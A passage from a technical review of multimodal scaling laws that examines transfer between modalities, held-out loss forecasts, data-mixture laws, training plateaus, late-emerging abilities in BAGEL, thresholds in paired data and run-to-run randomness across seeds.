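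The coefficient for the effect of images on text shows why individual coefficients are hard to interpret. Fitting without the largest of the six model sizes halves it, from −0.558 to −0.277. But the capacity coefficient for text grows in magnitude, from −0.457 to −0.706, so the sum of the two hardly changes, from −1.02 to −0.98. When text and images are the only modalities, both corrections depend on the image share, so the fit can separate them only by whether the damage fades with a larger model or with more data.

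Sharing multiplies N by exp(c·h) and D by exp(v·h), where h is the image share. Because compute is proportional to N times D, matching the text loss of a text-only run takes exp(−(c + v)·h) times the compute, counting only the compute spent on text tokens. With 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 image tokens per text token, the extra compute is about 10%, 18% and 26%. These figures are roughly 1.5 to 2 times what Wu and colleagues measured for the same ratios, which is fairly close for studies with different models, tokenizers and data. Under both laws, the percentage of extra compute for a given mixture is also the same at every scale. The overall effect on text is therefore better established than its division into lost capacity and lost data.

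Khandelwal and colleagues also removed each kind of correction in turn. Dropping the repetition correction raised the average error by 49%, and dropping the capacity correction raised it by 38%. Dropping all six transfer coefficients left the average error almost unchanged and raised the worst error only from 2.16% to 2.61%. In forecasts for the largest model, the transfer coefficients helped when the fit used just the two smallest sizes, cutting the worst error from 10.6% to 8.3%. When the fit used five sizes, the law did slightly better without them, with an error of 2.2% compared with 2.5%.

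These tests are good evidence that a multimodal law needs some interaction term, but weaker evidence that it needs a separate coefficient for each direction. Khandelwal and colleagues rely on the transfer coefficients when they call vision the most disruptive modality, so that ranking is less secure than the loss forecasts. The ordinary exponents are not fully settled either, since the paper's main table gives α for images as 0.50 and the appendix gives 0.568 for what should be the same fit.

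The two laws also differ in what they predict at unlimited scale. Aghajanyan and colleagues include a term, C_ij, for a gain that remains at any scale. Khandelwal and colleagues leave it out, so every interaction in their law shrinks to zero. They reason that with unlimited images and a large enough model, text could not lower the loss on images any further. They allow for a permanent gain when the target is the joint probability of paired data, since a caption carries information about its picture. For separate collections of speech and text, their argument implies that C_ij can only be an approximation over the range of sizes tested.

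### Forecasts for three new runs

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the complete law on three held-out runs. One trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model from scratch on 200 billion tokens, 185 billion of them text. The other two continued training an 8.3-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 100 billion text tokens. One added 10 billion text tokens and 20 billion each of images and audio, with the images and audio repeated twice. The other added 40 billion text tokens and 5 billion each of images and audio.

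Eight of the nine forecasts were within 2.6% of the measured loss. Five were within 1.1%, although the paper's summary gives the number as six. The table gives each error as a share of the whole loss and, in brackets, as a share of the reducible loss, calculated from the fitted floors.

| Held-out run | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6B, from scratch | +2.5% (+12%) | −0.1% (−1%) | −2.1% (−13%) |
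| 8.3B, continued, mostly images and audio | −6.7% (−21%) | +0.1% (+1%) | −0.1% (−1%) |
| 8.3B, continued, mostly text | −1.0% (−4%) | +1.7% (+13%) | −0.1% (−1%) |

The bracketed figures are a fairer measure of the law's accuracy, because most of each loss is irreducible. By this measure the law is very accurate in some cases and off by an eighth in others. Khandelwal and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.999 between forecasts and results, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. Losses are near 2.6 for text, 5.2 for audio and 6.4 for images, so guessing each modality's average would already give a correlation of 0.997. The test from scratch is also a modest extrapolation, since the model is only 1.5 times larger than the largest in the fit.

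The only large forecasting error was for text loss in the continued run with mostly images and audio. The forecast was 2.60, and the run ended at 2.78. Text loss rose sharply when the new data came in, and 10 billion text tokens were too few to bring it back down, though it recovered in the run with 40 billion. Khandelwal and colleagues expect that longer training would have closed the gap, but they did not test this.

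The miss exposes an assumption of the law, that only the total amounts of data matter and not their order. For the continued runs, the researchers added the old and new text tokens together, as if they had all been in one mixture. A matched comparison in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and Oxford, confirms that order matters. It used mixtures of experts with 13.5 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. One was trained on text and images together from the start, and another was given the same number of images but only after 60% of the training. The late start lowered average accuracy on language benchmarks from 52.9% to 51.8% and raised the image-generation loss from 0.261 to 0.269. Interaction terms fitted to runs with a constant mixture can't capture such differences.

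### Help and harm under one average

In the main fit of Khandelwal and colleagues, text interferes with images, with a coefficient of −0.583. But their image loss combines image understanding (predicting a caption from a picture) with image generation (predicting a picture from a caption). When they refitted the image-side constants for each task, the effect of text was +0.400 for understanding and −0.716 for generation. In a mixture with 90% text, each image token is worth 1.43 tokens for understanding and 0.52 for generation. A developer who looked only at the combined coefficient would conclude that text harms a chart-reading model, when it probably helps.

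*Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with averaging losses over tasks. With more multimodal data, its models' text loss hardly changed, while their losses for generating and describing images fell considerably. An average would hide this difference. The models start from a pre-trained language model, so they are not native multimodal models.

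*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also finds that text helps image understanding, but it contradicts the negative result for generation. In its experiments, the image data stayed at 50 billion tokens while the added text ranged from 0 to 200 billion tokens. Scores on image understanding rose with every addition, and the loss on image generation fell. Training on image understanding also improved generation, while training on generation had little effect on language or image understanding.

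The disagreement does not seem to come from the way the models generate images. The main models in the Meta and Oxford study learn to remove noise from images, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues' models predict discrete image tokens. But the Meta and Oxford researchers repeated their experiment with discrete tokens and saw the same trend.

A more likely explanation is how much of the network the modalities share. By default, the models in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* have separate feed-forward layers for text and images. These layers process each token on its own, while the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, are shared. One experiment compared different degrees of sharing on very simple data: single-color images and words made of one repeated letter. When the modalities shared everything, text perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 0.272 higher with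 joint training than with separate training, and image loss was 0.054 higher. With separate feed-forward layers, joint training instead lowered perplexity by 0.211 and image loss by 0.017. Most of this gain disappeared when the attention layers were also separate.

A mixture of experts could in principle learn by itself to send text and image tokens to different experts, but the models of Khandelwal and colleagues did not. The router distributed the two kinds of token across experts in almost the same way, with a divergence of 0.003 to 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the largest model. They suspect that this is partly due to a training penalty that pushes the router to use all experts equally. Their capacity coefficients therefore describe modalities competing inside the same experts. A model with experts reserved for each modality might have quite different coefficients, possibly with a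 different sign for generation. Nobody has yet compared the two designs on the same data.

The type of visual data matters too. With separate feed-forward layers, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that single-color images lowered text perplexity by 0.211, while natural photographs raised it by 0.075 and video by 0.052. The researchers infer that simple data produce synergy and complex data produce competition. The smaller changes are weak evidence for this because all runs used the same seed. If perplexity was near 16, as in the study's longer runs, a rise of 0.075 would raise the loss by about 0.2%. Judging by the models of Khandelwal and colleagues, a change of seed alone might produce a difference that small.

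Some of the harm to text may come from captions rather than pictures. Tong and colleagues traced the harm to the wording of captions, which differs from ordinary text, and found that video without text complemented language. That conflicts with the small rise in perplexity from video, though the two studies used different video data. *More Than Seeing* (2026) found that removing the visual content from matched runs barely changed the scaling law for text or the average scores on 15 text benchmarks. Khandelwal and colleagues used only captioned images, so their coefficient for the effect of images on text may partly measure the effect of the captions, and better captions could change it.

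Even a coefficient for a single task averages over concepts that a model may or may not transfer from another task. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used synthetic scenes of simple objects and removed one concept at a time from the image-generation data while keeping it in the image-understanding data. Models could still draw some of the missing spatial relations, sizes and object counts. For missing colors and shapes, they did no better than models that had never encountered them in either task.

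### Fitting the loss to the mixture directly

A planner who only needs the best mixture can avoid much of this uncertainty by treating the loss as a function of the mixture, without separating capacity from transfer. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, take this approach for text models, vision models and native multimodal models. Their simpler law adds a mixture term to the standard one:

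L = E + 1/(Σ C_i·h_i^(γ_i)) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here h_i is the share of each kind of data, and the constants C_i and γ_i determine how much that data helps reduce the loss. Since the mixture term does not involve N or D, the best mixture is the same at every scale. In a second version, called the joint law, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can shift as the budget grows.

Shukor and colleagues used plain text, image–caption pairs and interleaved documents for the multimodal test. They fitted both laws to models with at most 932 million parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 2.3 and 8 billion parameters on new mixtures. The average error was 0.62% for the simpler law and 0.58% for the joint law. The largest test model was almost nine times the size of the largest fitted model, a much longer extrapolation than in Khandelwal and colleagues' from-scratch test.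 About ten mixtures were enough to fit the laws.

According to the joint law, larger models should get more plain text, and longer runs should get fewer interleaved documents. But models trained on mixtures chosen using either law did about equally well, and both beat uniform mixtures and those from earlier work. The models produce only text, so the test did not include image generation, the task on which the other studies disagree. The laws also assume that no training data is repeated.

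*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) also finds that a rough description of the data mixture can be enough. Its law for caption loss was fitted to plain text and captioned images, but it still holds when the mixture includes interleaved documents, provided their tokens are counted as text and they make up no more than about a quarter of the multimodal data. Giving interleaved tokens an exchange rate of 0.18 improves the forecasts slightly but adds a constant to the law.

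Shukor and colleagues tried a version of their law in which the exponents α and β also depend on the mixture. This did not reduce the average error for multimodal models, which was 0.60%, against 0.58% with fixed exponents. Within the range they tested, the mixture changes the size of the terms in the law, but there is no sign that it changes how fast they shrink.

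## The view that a smooth average loss hides abrupt changes

Most of the laws so far predict averages over many examples, and some also average over tasks or modalities. An average can fall smoothly while one component stays flat for a long time and then drops. A developer may therefore have an accurate forecast of the average and still know little about when, or whether, the model will learn something specific.

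Three results support this view for multimodal models. In some runs, one modality stopped improving for long stretches. In one large model, certain abilities appeared late in training. In small classification tasks, models learned nothing from combining two inputs until they had enough paired examples. Only the third result concerns a jump that appears as the amount of data increases. Such a jump is a more serious problem for forecasts from small runs than a jump within a single run.

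### How steps can add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a model learns a hundred skills, each at a different moment, and each lowers the average loss by 0.01 nats within a short stretch of training. The loss falls by one nat in total, and no single drop stands out. If one skill accounted for half of the fall, its drop would be visible in the curve.

There is some evidence for this view in text-only models. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tracked the loss on individual examples and grouped those whose losses changed at the same time. In a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers, the groups matched the positions of the digits. Because one example can depend on several skills, they also split each change in loss into contributions from different directions in the model's parameter space, and this also picked out the skill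 of carrying a digit. They date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the results are better evidence that models learn skills at different times than that they learn each one suddenly.

Sudden learning is also compatible with a power law. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) summarizes the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, in which language models learn discrete skills abruptly and the sum of many such steps is a smooth curve. In a simple version, the model learns the most useful skills first, and the k-th skill lowers the loss in proportion to k^(−1−s), where s is a positive constant. After n skills, the loss that remains to be removed is proportional to

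Σ k^(−1−s) over all k > n ≈ n^(−s)/s

This is a power law in n. If the number of skills grows as a power of model size or data, the loss is a power law in those too. Abrupt and gradual learning could both produce this curve, so a good fit to the standard scaling law doesn't show which one occurred. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure the skills separately.

### Modalities that stall during a run

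Aghajanyan and colleagues tracked each modality separately in models trained on two modalities at once. Average perplexity fell smoothly, but the curves for single modalities often had flat stretches. In one example, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on equal parts speech and text, made no progress on speech for about 15,000 steps. At a million tokens per step, that is about 15 billion tokens, roughly half of them speech. The researchers compare this pattern to coordinate ascent, an optimization method that improves one variable at a time while holding the others fixed.

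The average loss hides such a plateau because the other modality keeps improving. If text and speech count equally and the speech loss is flat, the average still falls, but more slowly, at half the rate of the text loss. A developer who ended the run during the plateau would have trained on billions of speech tokens without any improvement on speech.

Most of the plateaus disappeared as model size grew. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured the share of each curve, excluding the warm-up period, in which the loss did not decrease. They attribute the decline to larger networks having enough capacity to improve on both modalities at the same time. Among models with 6.7 billion parameters, this share was strongly correlated with α_ij, the exponent in their law that sets how fast competition between two modalities fades with model size, but had no correlation with β_ij, the matching exponent for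 data.

If that is right, plateaus are mainly a problem for the small runs used to fit a scaling law, and the large run should go more smoothly than those runs suggest. However, the correlation rests on at most seven pairs of modalities. Larger models also had more gradient spikes, a different kind of instability in which the computed correction to the parameters suddenly becomes very large.

The smooth averages are also partly a result of how Aghajanyan and colleagues ran the experiments. When perplexity had not fallen for 500 million tokens, they restarted the run with a lower learning rate. The speech plateau lasted about thirty times as long, so they presumably applied this rule to the average rather than to each modality, and would have restarted any run whose average stalled. They reported the plateaus but not how steeply the loss fell afterwards, so a plateau in their data need not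 have ended in a sudden drop.

A mathematical theory of such stalls exists, but it doesn't fit these models well. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) studies simplified networks whose output is a linear function of their input, so that the length of each phase of learning can be calculated. A network that combines the modalities only in a later layer learns one of them, stalls, and then learns the other, while a network that combines them in the first layer learns both at almost the same time. Aghajanyan and colleagues fed all tokens into one network from the start and still saw plateaus, so their own explanation, competition for capacity, is more plausible for their runs than late fusion.

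### Abilities that appear late in training

The best-known multimodal example of abilities that appear late in training is BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. Deng, Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance and several academic partners described it in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025). It has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active for each token. The team calls an ability "emerging" if it is absent in earlier stages of training and present in later ones, and reports that the loss curves gave no explicit sign of these abilities.

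Deng and colleagues tested saved checkpoints on four kinds of task to find out when each ability appeared. They recorded how many training tokens the model had seen when it reached 85% of its peak score.

| Ability | Test | Tokens to reach 85% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding images | Average of six benchmarks | 0.18 trillion |
| Generating images from text | GenEval | 0.68 trillion |
| Ordinary image editing | GEdit-Bench | 2.64 trillion |
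| "Intelligent" editing | IntelligentBench | 3.61 trillion |

Intelligent editing covers requests that take some reasoning, such as showing a closed cabinet with its drawers open. The BAGEL team measures it with its own 350-item test, IntelligentBench, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points and the total is rescaled to 100. BAGEL's score rose from 15 to 45 late in training, far more than the standard error from the choice of items, which is at most 2.7 points. Before about 3.5 trillion tokens, the model tended to return the input image almost unchanged. After that, it began to make sensible edits.

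The token counts in the table show the order of the changes, but not whether any of them was abrupt. A score that follows the smooth curve S·(1 − e^(−D/τ)), where D is the number of training tokens and τ sets the pace, reaches 85% of its peak S at D ≈ 1.9τ, so two smooth curves with different values of τ can reach 85% at very different token counts. The peak also depends on when training stops, at least if the score is still rising.

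Deng and colleagues describe emergence as a sudden and dramatic change, but they write that intelligent editing improved "gradually and significantly" after 3 trillion tokens. Their numbers fit gradual improvement. The score peaked at 45, so the 85% mark is about 38. If the score was still 15 at 3 trillion tokens, it gained 23 points over the next 0.6 trillion, or about an eighth of the two main training stages. That rise is fast but hardly a jump, and a coarse score can make gradual progress look more sudden than it is.

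BAGEL was also built from pretrained parts. Deng and colleagues used an existing language model (Qwen2.5), an existing image encoder, and a ready-made component that compresses images and reconstructs them. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *BAGEL 7B MoT*, the language model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. The token counts exclude all of this earlier training, which probably explains some of the gap between understanding, which came first, and editing, for which the model had no comparable preparation.

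A more serious problem is that the training setup changed shortly before the rise in intelligent editing. In the second main stage, the developers raised the maximum side length of generated images from 512 to 1,024 pixels, the context window from 16,000 to 40,000 tokens, and the share of interleaved data, which mix text with several images or video frames, from 25% to 45%. The change came at 2.5 trillion tokens according to the paper's training table and at 3 trillion according to its discussion. In either case, most of the improvement came afterwards.

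The share of interleaved web documents tripled at the stage change, from 5% to 15%. The team also took its training examples for conceptual edits, a kind of request that IntelligentBench includes, from these documents. If the shares refer to tokens and the change came at 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had seen about 0.29 trillion tokens of web documents by 3.61 trillion, 57% of them after the change. A skill that improved in proportion to the amount of this data would have begun to improve three times as fast at the change, even if nothing abrupt happened inside the model.

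Deng and colleagues say that the higher resolution barely affected ordinary editing, so it is a less likely cause, but the new data mixture could still be the cause. A second run that kept the first-stage settings would separate the effect of longer training from that of the new setup. A single run also can't establish whether the rise would come at the same point with another seed.

The stage change also weakens the claim about the loss curves. It altered both the data and the distribution of noise levels at which the model learned to generate images, so losses from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The absence of any sign of a new ability in those losses therefore means little.

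The order in which BAGEL's abilities appeared may be more predictable than their timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared text-only models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and found that they acquired skills in much the same order, even across model families and training data. The paper also predicted the learning curves of some composite tasks from the models' internal representations of related tasks, without testing the composite tasks directly. BAGEL's order fits this pattern, since editing requires both understanding and generation. When Deng and colleagues removed the understanding encoder's tokens, the score for intelligent editing fell by 16%, while ordinary editing hardly changed.

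### Information that exists only in the combination

Ma and Narayanan study abruptness in a setting where they control exactly what each modality can teach. They use partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two inputs X₁ and X₂ carry about a label Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The left side is the number of nats by which knowing both inputs reduces uncertainty about the label. R is redundant information, which either input supplies on its own. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each input. S is synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. Synergy in this sense is a property of the data and the label, and is different from the synergy in which joint training gives a lower loss than separate training.

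Their main experiment has one digit for each part. A picture shows four handwritten digits, a recording contains four spoken ones, and the label is a new four-digit number:

- The first digit is the picture's first digit (U₁).
- The second is the recording's second digit (U₂).
- The third is the third digit of both, which always agree (R).
- The fourth is the last digit of the sum of the two fourth digits (S).

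If the picture shows 3, 8, 5, 6 and the recording has 1, 4, 5, 7, the label is 3453. Its last digit is 3 because 6 + 7 = 13. Someone who sees only the picture knows the 6 but not the 7, so all ten values of the last digit remain equally likely.

Ma and Narayanan added random errors to 10% of the labels, so the best possible loss is 0.545 nats per digit, compared with ln 10 ≈ 2.303 for guessing. Each of the four parts is worth the difference, 1.758 nats. The researchers then varied how many pictures and recordings were paired, keeping the total number of each fixed. Unpaired examples lacked one input but kept their labels.

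With plenty of data, the models learned the first three digits quickly, while the sum stayed at chance and improved only later. If the first three digits are at their best possible loss and the sum is at chance, the average loss is (3 × 0.545 + 2.303)/4 ≈ 0.98 nats. The delay shows up as a plateau in the average because the sum is a quarter of what there is to learn.

Most multimodal data offer much less synergistic information. For VQA, a standard collection of questions about images, Ma and Narayanan estimate S at 0.144 nats, or 6% of the information in the two inputs. The loss on VQA fell steadily after the first few pairs. A delay in the synergistic part might be too small to see, or there might be no delay, and the average loss doesn't show which.

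The models learned to predict the sum only from pictures paired with recordings. In one test with little data, adding 24,000 unpaired pictures or recordings lowered the average loss from 1.26 to 1.10 nats but did not improve predictions of the sum. This is partly by design, since a picture without its recording carries no information about the sum. But the extra practice at recognizing digits could still have helped the models learn sums from the pairs they had, and it did not.

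Pairs also helped with the other three digits. Models trained on few pairs did worse on these digits when given both inputs than when given only the relevant one, apparently because they had not learned to ignore the irrelevant input. In the experiment with 128,000 pictures and 128,000 recordings, this gap disappeared after about 8,000 pairs.

### A threshold in the number of pairs

Ma and Narayanan describe the delay with a formula for n*, the number of distinct pairs a model needs before the synergistic loss starts to fall:

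n* = max(n_floor, r/k)

n_floor is the minimum number of different pairs, r is the minimum number of pairs the model must see, counting repeats, and k is the number of passes over the data. For the digit task, the estimates are about 2,900 for n_floor and about 40,000 for r.

| Passes k | r/k | Threshold n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 4,000 pairs |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,900 pairs |
| 40 | 1,000 | 2,900 pairs |

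Up to about 14 passes, repetition can make up for having fewer different pairs. Beyond that, further repetition does not lower the minimum number of different pairs needed.

A forecast from small runs would miss a threshold like this. Suppose a developer trains for ten passes with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pairs. The sum stays at chance in all three runs, so the fitted curve is flat and the developer concludes that more pairs would not help, even though improvement begins at 4,000.

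The existence of a threshold in this task is much better established than its size. In a robustness check with 32,000 pictures, 32,000 recordings and 40 passes, the formula gives a threshold of 2,900 pairs, but the main network performed above chance only from 32,000 pairs, a transformer from 24,000 and a simpler feed-forward network from 16,000. In another experiment with 40 passes, the threshold was about 40,000 pairs when the sum made up a quarter of the total loss, 20,000 when it made up half and 12,000 when it made up three quarters. The threshold therefore depends on the architecture and on the sum's share of the loss, and the formula includes neither.

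In that last experiment, the threshold was roughly inversely proportional to the sum's share of the loss. If the same relation held for a skill that made up 1% of the loss, the threshold would be about a million pairs, though this is a long extrapolation from one artificial task. BAGEL's training data include 500 million image–text pairs for understanding alone, so a threshold of a million would be a problem only for combinations that are rare in the data.

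Some of the delay may come from the arithmetic rather than the pairing. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes small transformers that learn tasks such as adding up the numbers in a moving window. These models have only one modality, but they also stay on a plateau for a long time and then improve suddenly. Ma and Narayanan's third task, NLVR2, suggests that arithmetic isn't the whole explanation. In this task, a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true, and models given only the photographs or only the sentence stay at 50% accuracy. The loss was also flat at first and then dropped, although the number of pairs needed varied from run to run and some runs never did better than chance.

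The order of the data also mattered. The synergistic loss fell by 0.60 nats when pairs and unpaired examples were mixed throughout training, but by only 0.15 when all the pairs came at the end. When all the pairs came at the start, the models learned the sum and then forgot it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* likewise reports that in generative training, joint training gave better results on visual tasks than any staged order it tested, though it did not look for thresholds. If order has a similar effect on synergistic information in large models, the number of pairs alone won't determine when they learn it.

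### A law with four channels

To forecast losses in such tasks, Ma and Narayanan replace the single data term of the standard law with one term for each kind of information:

L = E + A/N^α + L_R + L_U₁ + L_U₂ + L_S

Data from either modality lower the redundant term L_R, and data from one modality lower that modality's unique term. Only pairs lower the synergistic term L_S. In the simplest version of the law, each term falls roughly as a power of the relevant amount of data. Other versions give the synergistic term a threshold:

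L_S = B_S/(1 + (n_p/n*)^q)

B_S is the synergistic loss with no pairs, n_p is the number of pairs, and q sets how steep the drop is. With q = 4, for example, 94% of this loss remains at half the threshold n*, 50% at n* and 6% at twice n*. The curve is smooth, but training runs with far fewer than n* pairs give almost no information about where the drop will come.

Before the threshold, extra pictures should make extra recordings more valuable when the paired fraction is held fixed, because together they supply the pairs that the model needs. Including the threshold also lets the law represent this effect, which five of the six earlier published forms that Ma and Narayanan examined cannot do.

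For their main result, Ma and Narayanan fitted each law to runs with less than half of the data paired, then predicted the loss with all of it paired. The average error over the three tasks was 3.2% for the four-channel law and 10.4% for the best of the published laws, which they had extended to include pairing.

The 3.2% error came from the best of 16 versions of the new law. The median version had an error of 9.3%, only slightly below that of the best published law. But all four versions that combined a threshold with a discount for unpaired data had errors between 3.2% and 4.7%, so the good result was not a single lucky fit. Most of the advantage came from the digit task, where the error fell from 20.4% to 3.3%. That task has exactly the four parts that the law assumes, so it is a favorable test of the law.

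The researchers also fitted the laws to smaller datasets and predicted the results for larger ones, which is closer to what a developer needs before a large run. The same version's advantage nearly disappeared in this test, with an error of 4.5% against 5.1% for the best published law.

Ma and Narayanan did not test the law's model-size term, because they kept the model fixed when fitting each task. Their largest model has 210 million parameters, and all three tasks are supervised classification, in which the model learns to predict a label for each example. In generative pre-training, the model learns to predict the words and images themselves, and Ma and Narayanan leave open whether their law applies there. Researchers could test this by holding the amounts of text and images fixed, varying how many images come with their captions, and tracking the loss on the caption words that a model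 cannot guess from the text alone.

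## The view that part of the outcome is random

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end up on opposite sides of a threshold. If so, the best forecast for a large run is sometimes a range or a probability, even for someone who knows the scaling law exactly. A missed forecast alone is poor evidence for this view, because forecasts also miss for reasons other than chance.

### Four ways to miss a forecast

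The most common reason a forecast is uncertain is an imprecise fit, as in the bootstrap by Shukor and colleagues. More runs and better curve-fitting programs reduce this error, but most forecasts don't show it because they use a single best-fitting curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) replaces that curve with a probability distribution over curves, which at least makes the uncertainty visible.

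More runs are little help if the formula has the wrong shape. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits the loss of text models with two power-law terms instead of one:

L(C) = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

The faster-decaying term matters mostly at small compute C, and the slower one dominates at larger C. A single-term law fitted to the small runs would therefore underestimate the loss of the large ones. A better formula removes this error, provided the bend is already partly visible in the small runs.

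A change of regime outside the fitted range is harder to deal with, because the small runs may contain no usable sign of it. One example is the jump in text loss when Khandelwal and colleagues gave images and audio to a model trained only on text. More data help only if some runs come close to the change or pass it.

The remaining source of error is chance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured its effect on the loss of text models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across five runs that differed in both starting weights and data order, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two effects were independent, varying both would give about 0.0105, so a small disturbance of either kind seems to produce most of the spread. However, each standard deviation comes from only five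 runs and is uncertain by about a third.

Training with more random seeds gives a better estimate of the average result and the spread around it, but it doesn't show where in that spread the next run will fall.

### Two-peaked outcomes in language models

Chance does little harm to a plan when the results of training runs vary only slightly around one average. It matters more when they fall into two separate groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues looked for such groups in text-only models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), using far more random seeds than scaling studies usually do.

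| Task | Models | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another, on sequences twice as long as in training | Transformers with 1 to 8 layers | 250 |
| Adding numbers longer than those in training | Transformers with 1 to 12 layers | 200 |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 80 (the appendix gives 20 for the larger model) |
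| Turning statements into questions | Transformers with 3 to 6 layers | 80 |

In the addition task, the smallest networks all failed on the longer numbers. Once a network had three layers, or two attention heads in each of six layers, some runs did very well while others still failed, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs (those with at least 20% accuracy) rose gradually, and so did their average accuracy. But the most common result jumped from failure to high accuracy at one size.

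A simple formula shows how a gradual change can produce such a jump. If a fraction p of runs succeed with average score s and the rest fail with average score f, the average over all runs is

m = p·s + (1 − p)·f

When the probability of success, p, rises smoothly, the mean score, m, does too. But the most common result switches from the failure score, f, to the success score, s, when p passes about one half, and any single run scores near one or the other. Suppose p is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes, and a developer trains one model of each size. There is a 57% chance that the results show one clean jump from failure to success, which can come in any of four places. There is a 41% chance that a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

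Zhao and colleagues found that some of the 250 seeds in the counting task gave sudden curves and others gave nearly straight ones. They point out that the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate random draws. The success rate also doesn't always rise with size. In four-layer counting networks, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the layers became wider, while the average among successful runs kept rising.

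Training a large language model 80 times from scratch would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers reset only the last attention layer and the output layer of a finished model. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score for guessing. With more than 20%, every seed scored about 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached that level with 10% MMLU data, but its seeds split into two groups when there was less.

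This is good evidence that chance can decide whether a model picks up an answer format. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because the successful runs often did no better than guessing. It is also weaker evidence about full pre-training, because all the runs started from nearly the same trained network.

In the question task, a model could fit the training examples by moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English does, or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different results. Most six-layer models did better, reaching 100%, but some did worse, scoring 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

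In this task, the success rate itself could change sharply. Average accuracy jumped from near zero to 80% when sentences that favor the correct rule reached 10% of the relevant training data. The first successes in the addition task also appeared suddenly. A smooth shift in probabilities can explain some apparent jumps, but others remain after averaging over many seeds. The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring method did not create them.

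### A success rate for a multimodal task

The closest multimodal evidence comes from NLVR2, in which a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. Ma and Narayanan found no fixed threshold in the number of pairs here, unlike in their digit task. They therefore treat the number of pairs a run needs, n*, as a random variable whose base-2 logarithm is normally distributed with mean 11.32 and standard deviation 1.36. The median is about 2,550 pairs, and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 2.6.

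A run with n pairs succeeds if n is at least n*, so the chance of success is

P(n) = Φ((log₂ n − 11.32)/1.36)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Pairs n | log₂ n | Standard deviations from the mean | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.97 | −1.00 | 16% |
| 4,000 | 11.97 | +0.47 | 68% |
| 16,000 | 13.97 | +1.95 | 97% |

About 68 of a hundred runs with 4,000 pairs should succeed, give or take five, but nobody can say beforehand whether a particular run will. A developer who wants a 90% chance of success needs about 8,600 pairs, 3.3 times the median.

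The NLVR2 experiments consisted of 1,010 runs, with five seeds per setting. A goodness-of-fit test gave p = 0.81, so the results are compatible with this distribution, although other S-shaped curves might fit equally well. The runs also differed in the total amount of data and in the number of passes over it (one, two or three), but the formula includes only the number of pairs. If Ma and Narayanan combined runs of different lengths to estimate it, part of the spread comes from those differences rather than from chance.

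Their plots of NLVR2 loss against the share of paired data leave out the seeds that never started learning. The curves therefore show the expected loss of a successful run, which is too optimistic a forecast for a run that may fail. All the runs fine-tuned the same pre-trained model with the same learning rate. A different learning rate or a longer warm-up might make some of the failed runs succeed, in which case the success rate would depend on the training recipe as much as on the task.

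### Why the average loss barely moves

When Khandelwal and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, validation loss varied by less than 0.3%, which at first sight contradicts the view that part of the outcome is random. Their text forecast for the held-out model trained from scratch was off by 2.5%, more than eight times as much, so chance was probably a minor part of that error.

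But runs with different seeds can have nearly equal average losses and still differ in what they have learned. Suppose a skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on the tokens that require it, and one token in a thousand does. A run that never learns the skill has an average loss only 0.002 nats higher. Three seeds are also too few to reliably detect an occasional failure. If one run in ten failed, all three would succeed 73% of the time.

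Zhao and colleagues observed this contrast in their Qwen2.5 experiment. Across 80 seeds, the distribution of training losses had one nearly symmetrical peak, while the losses on MMLU questions fell into clusters.

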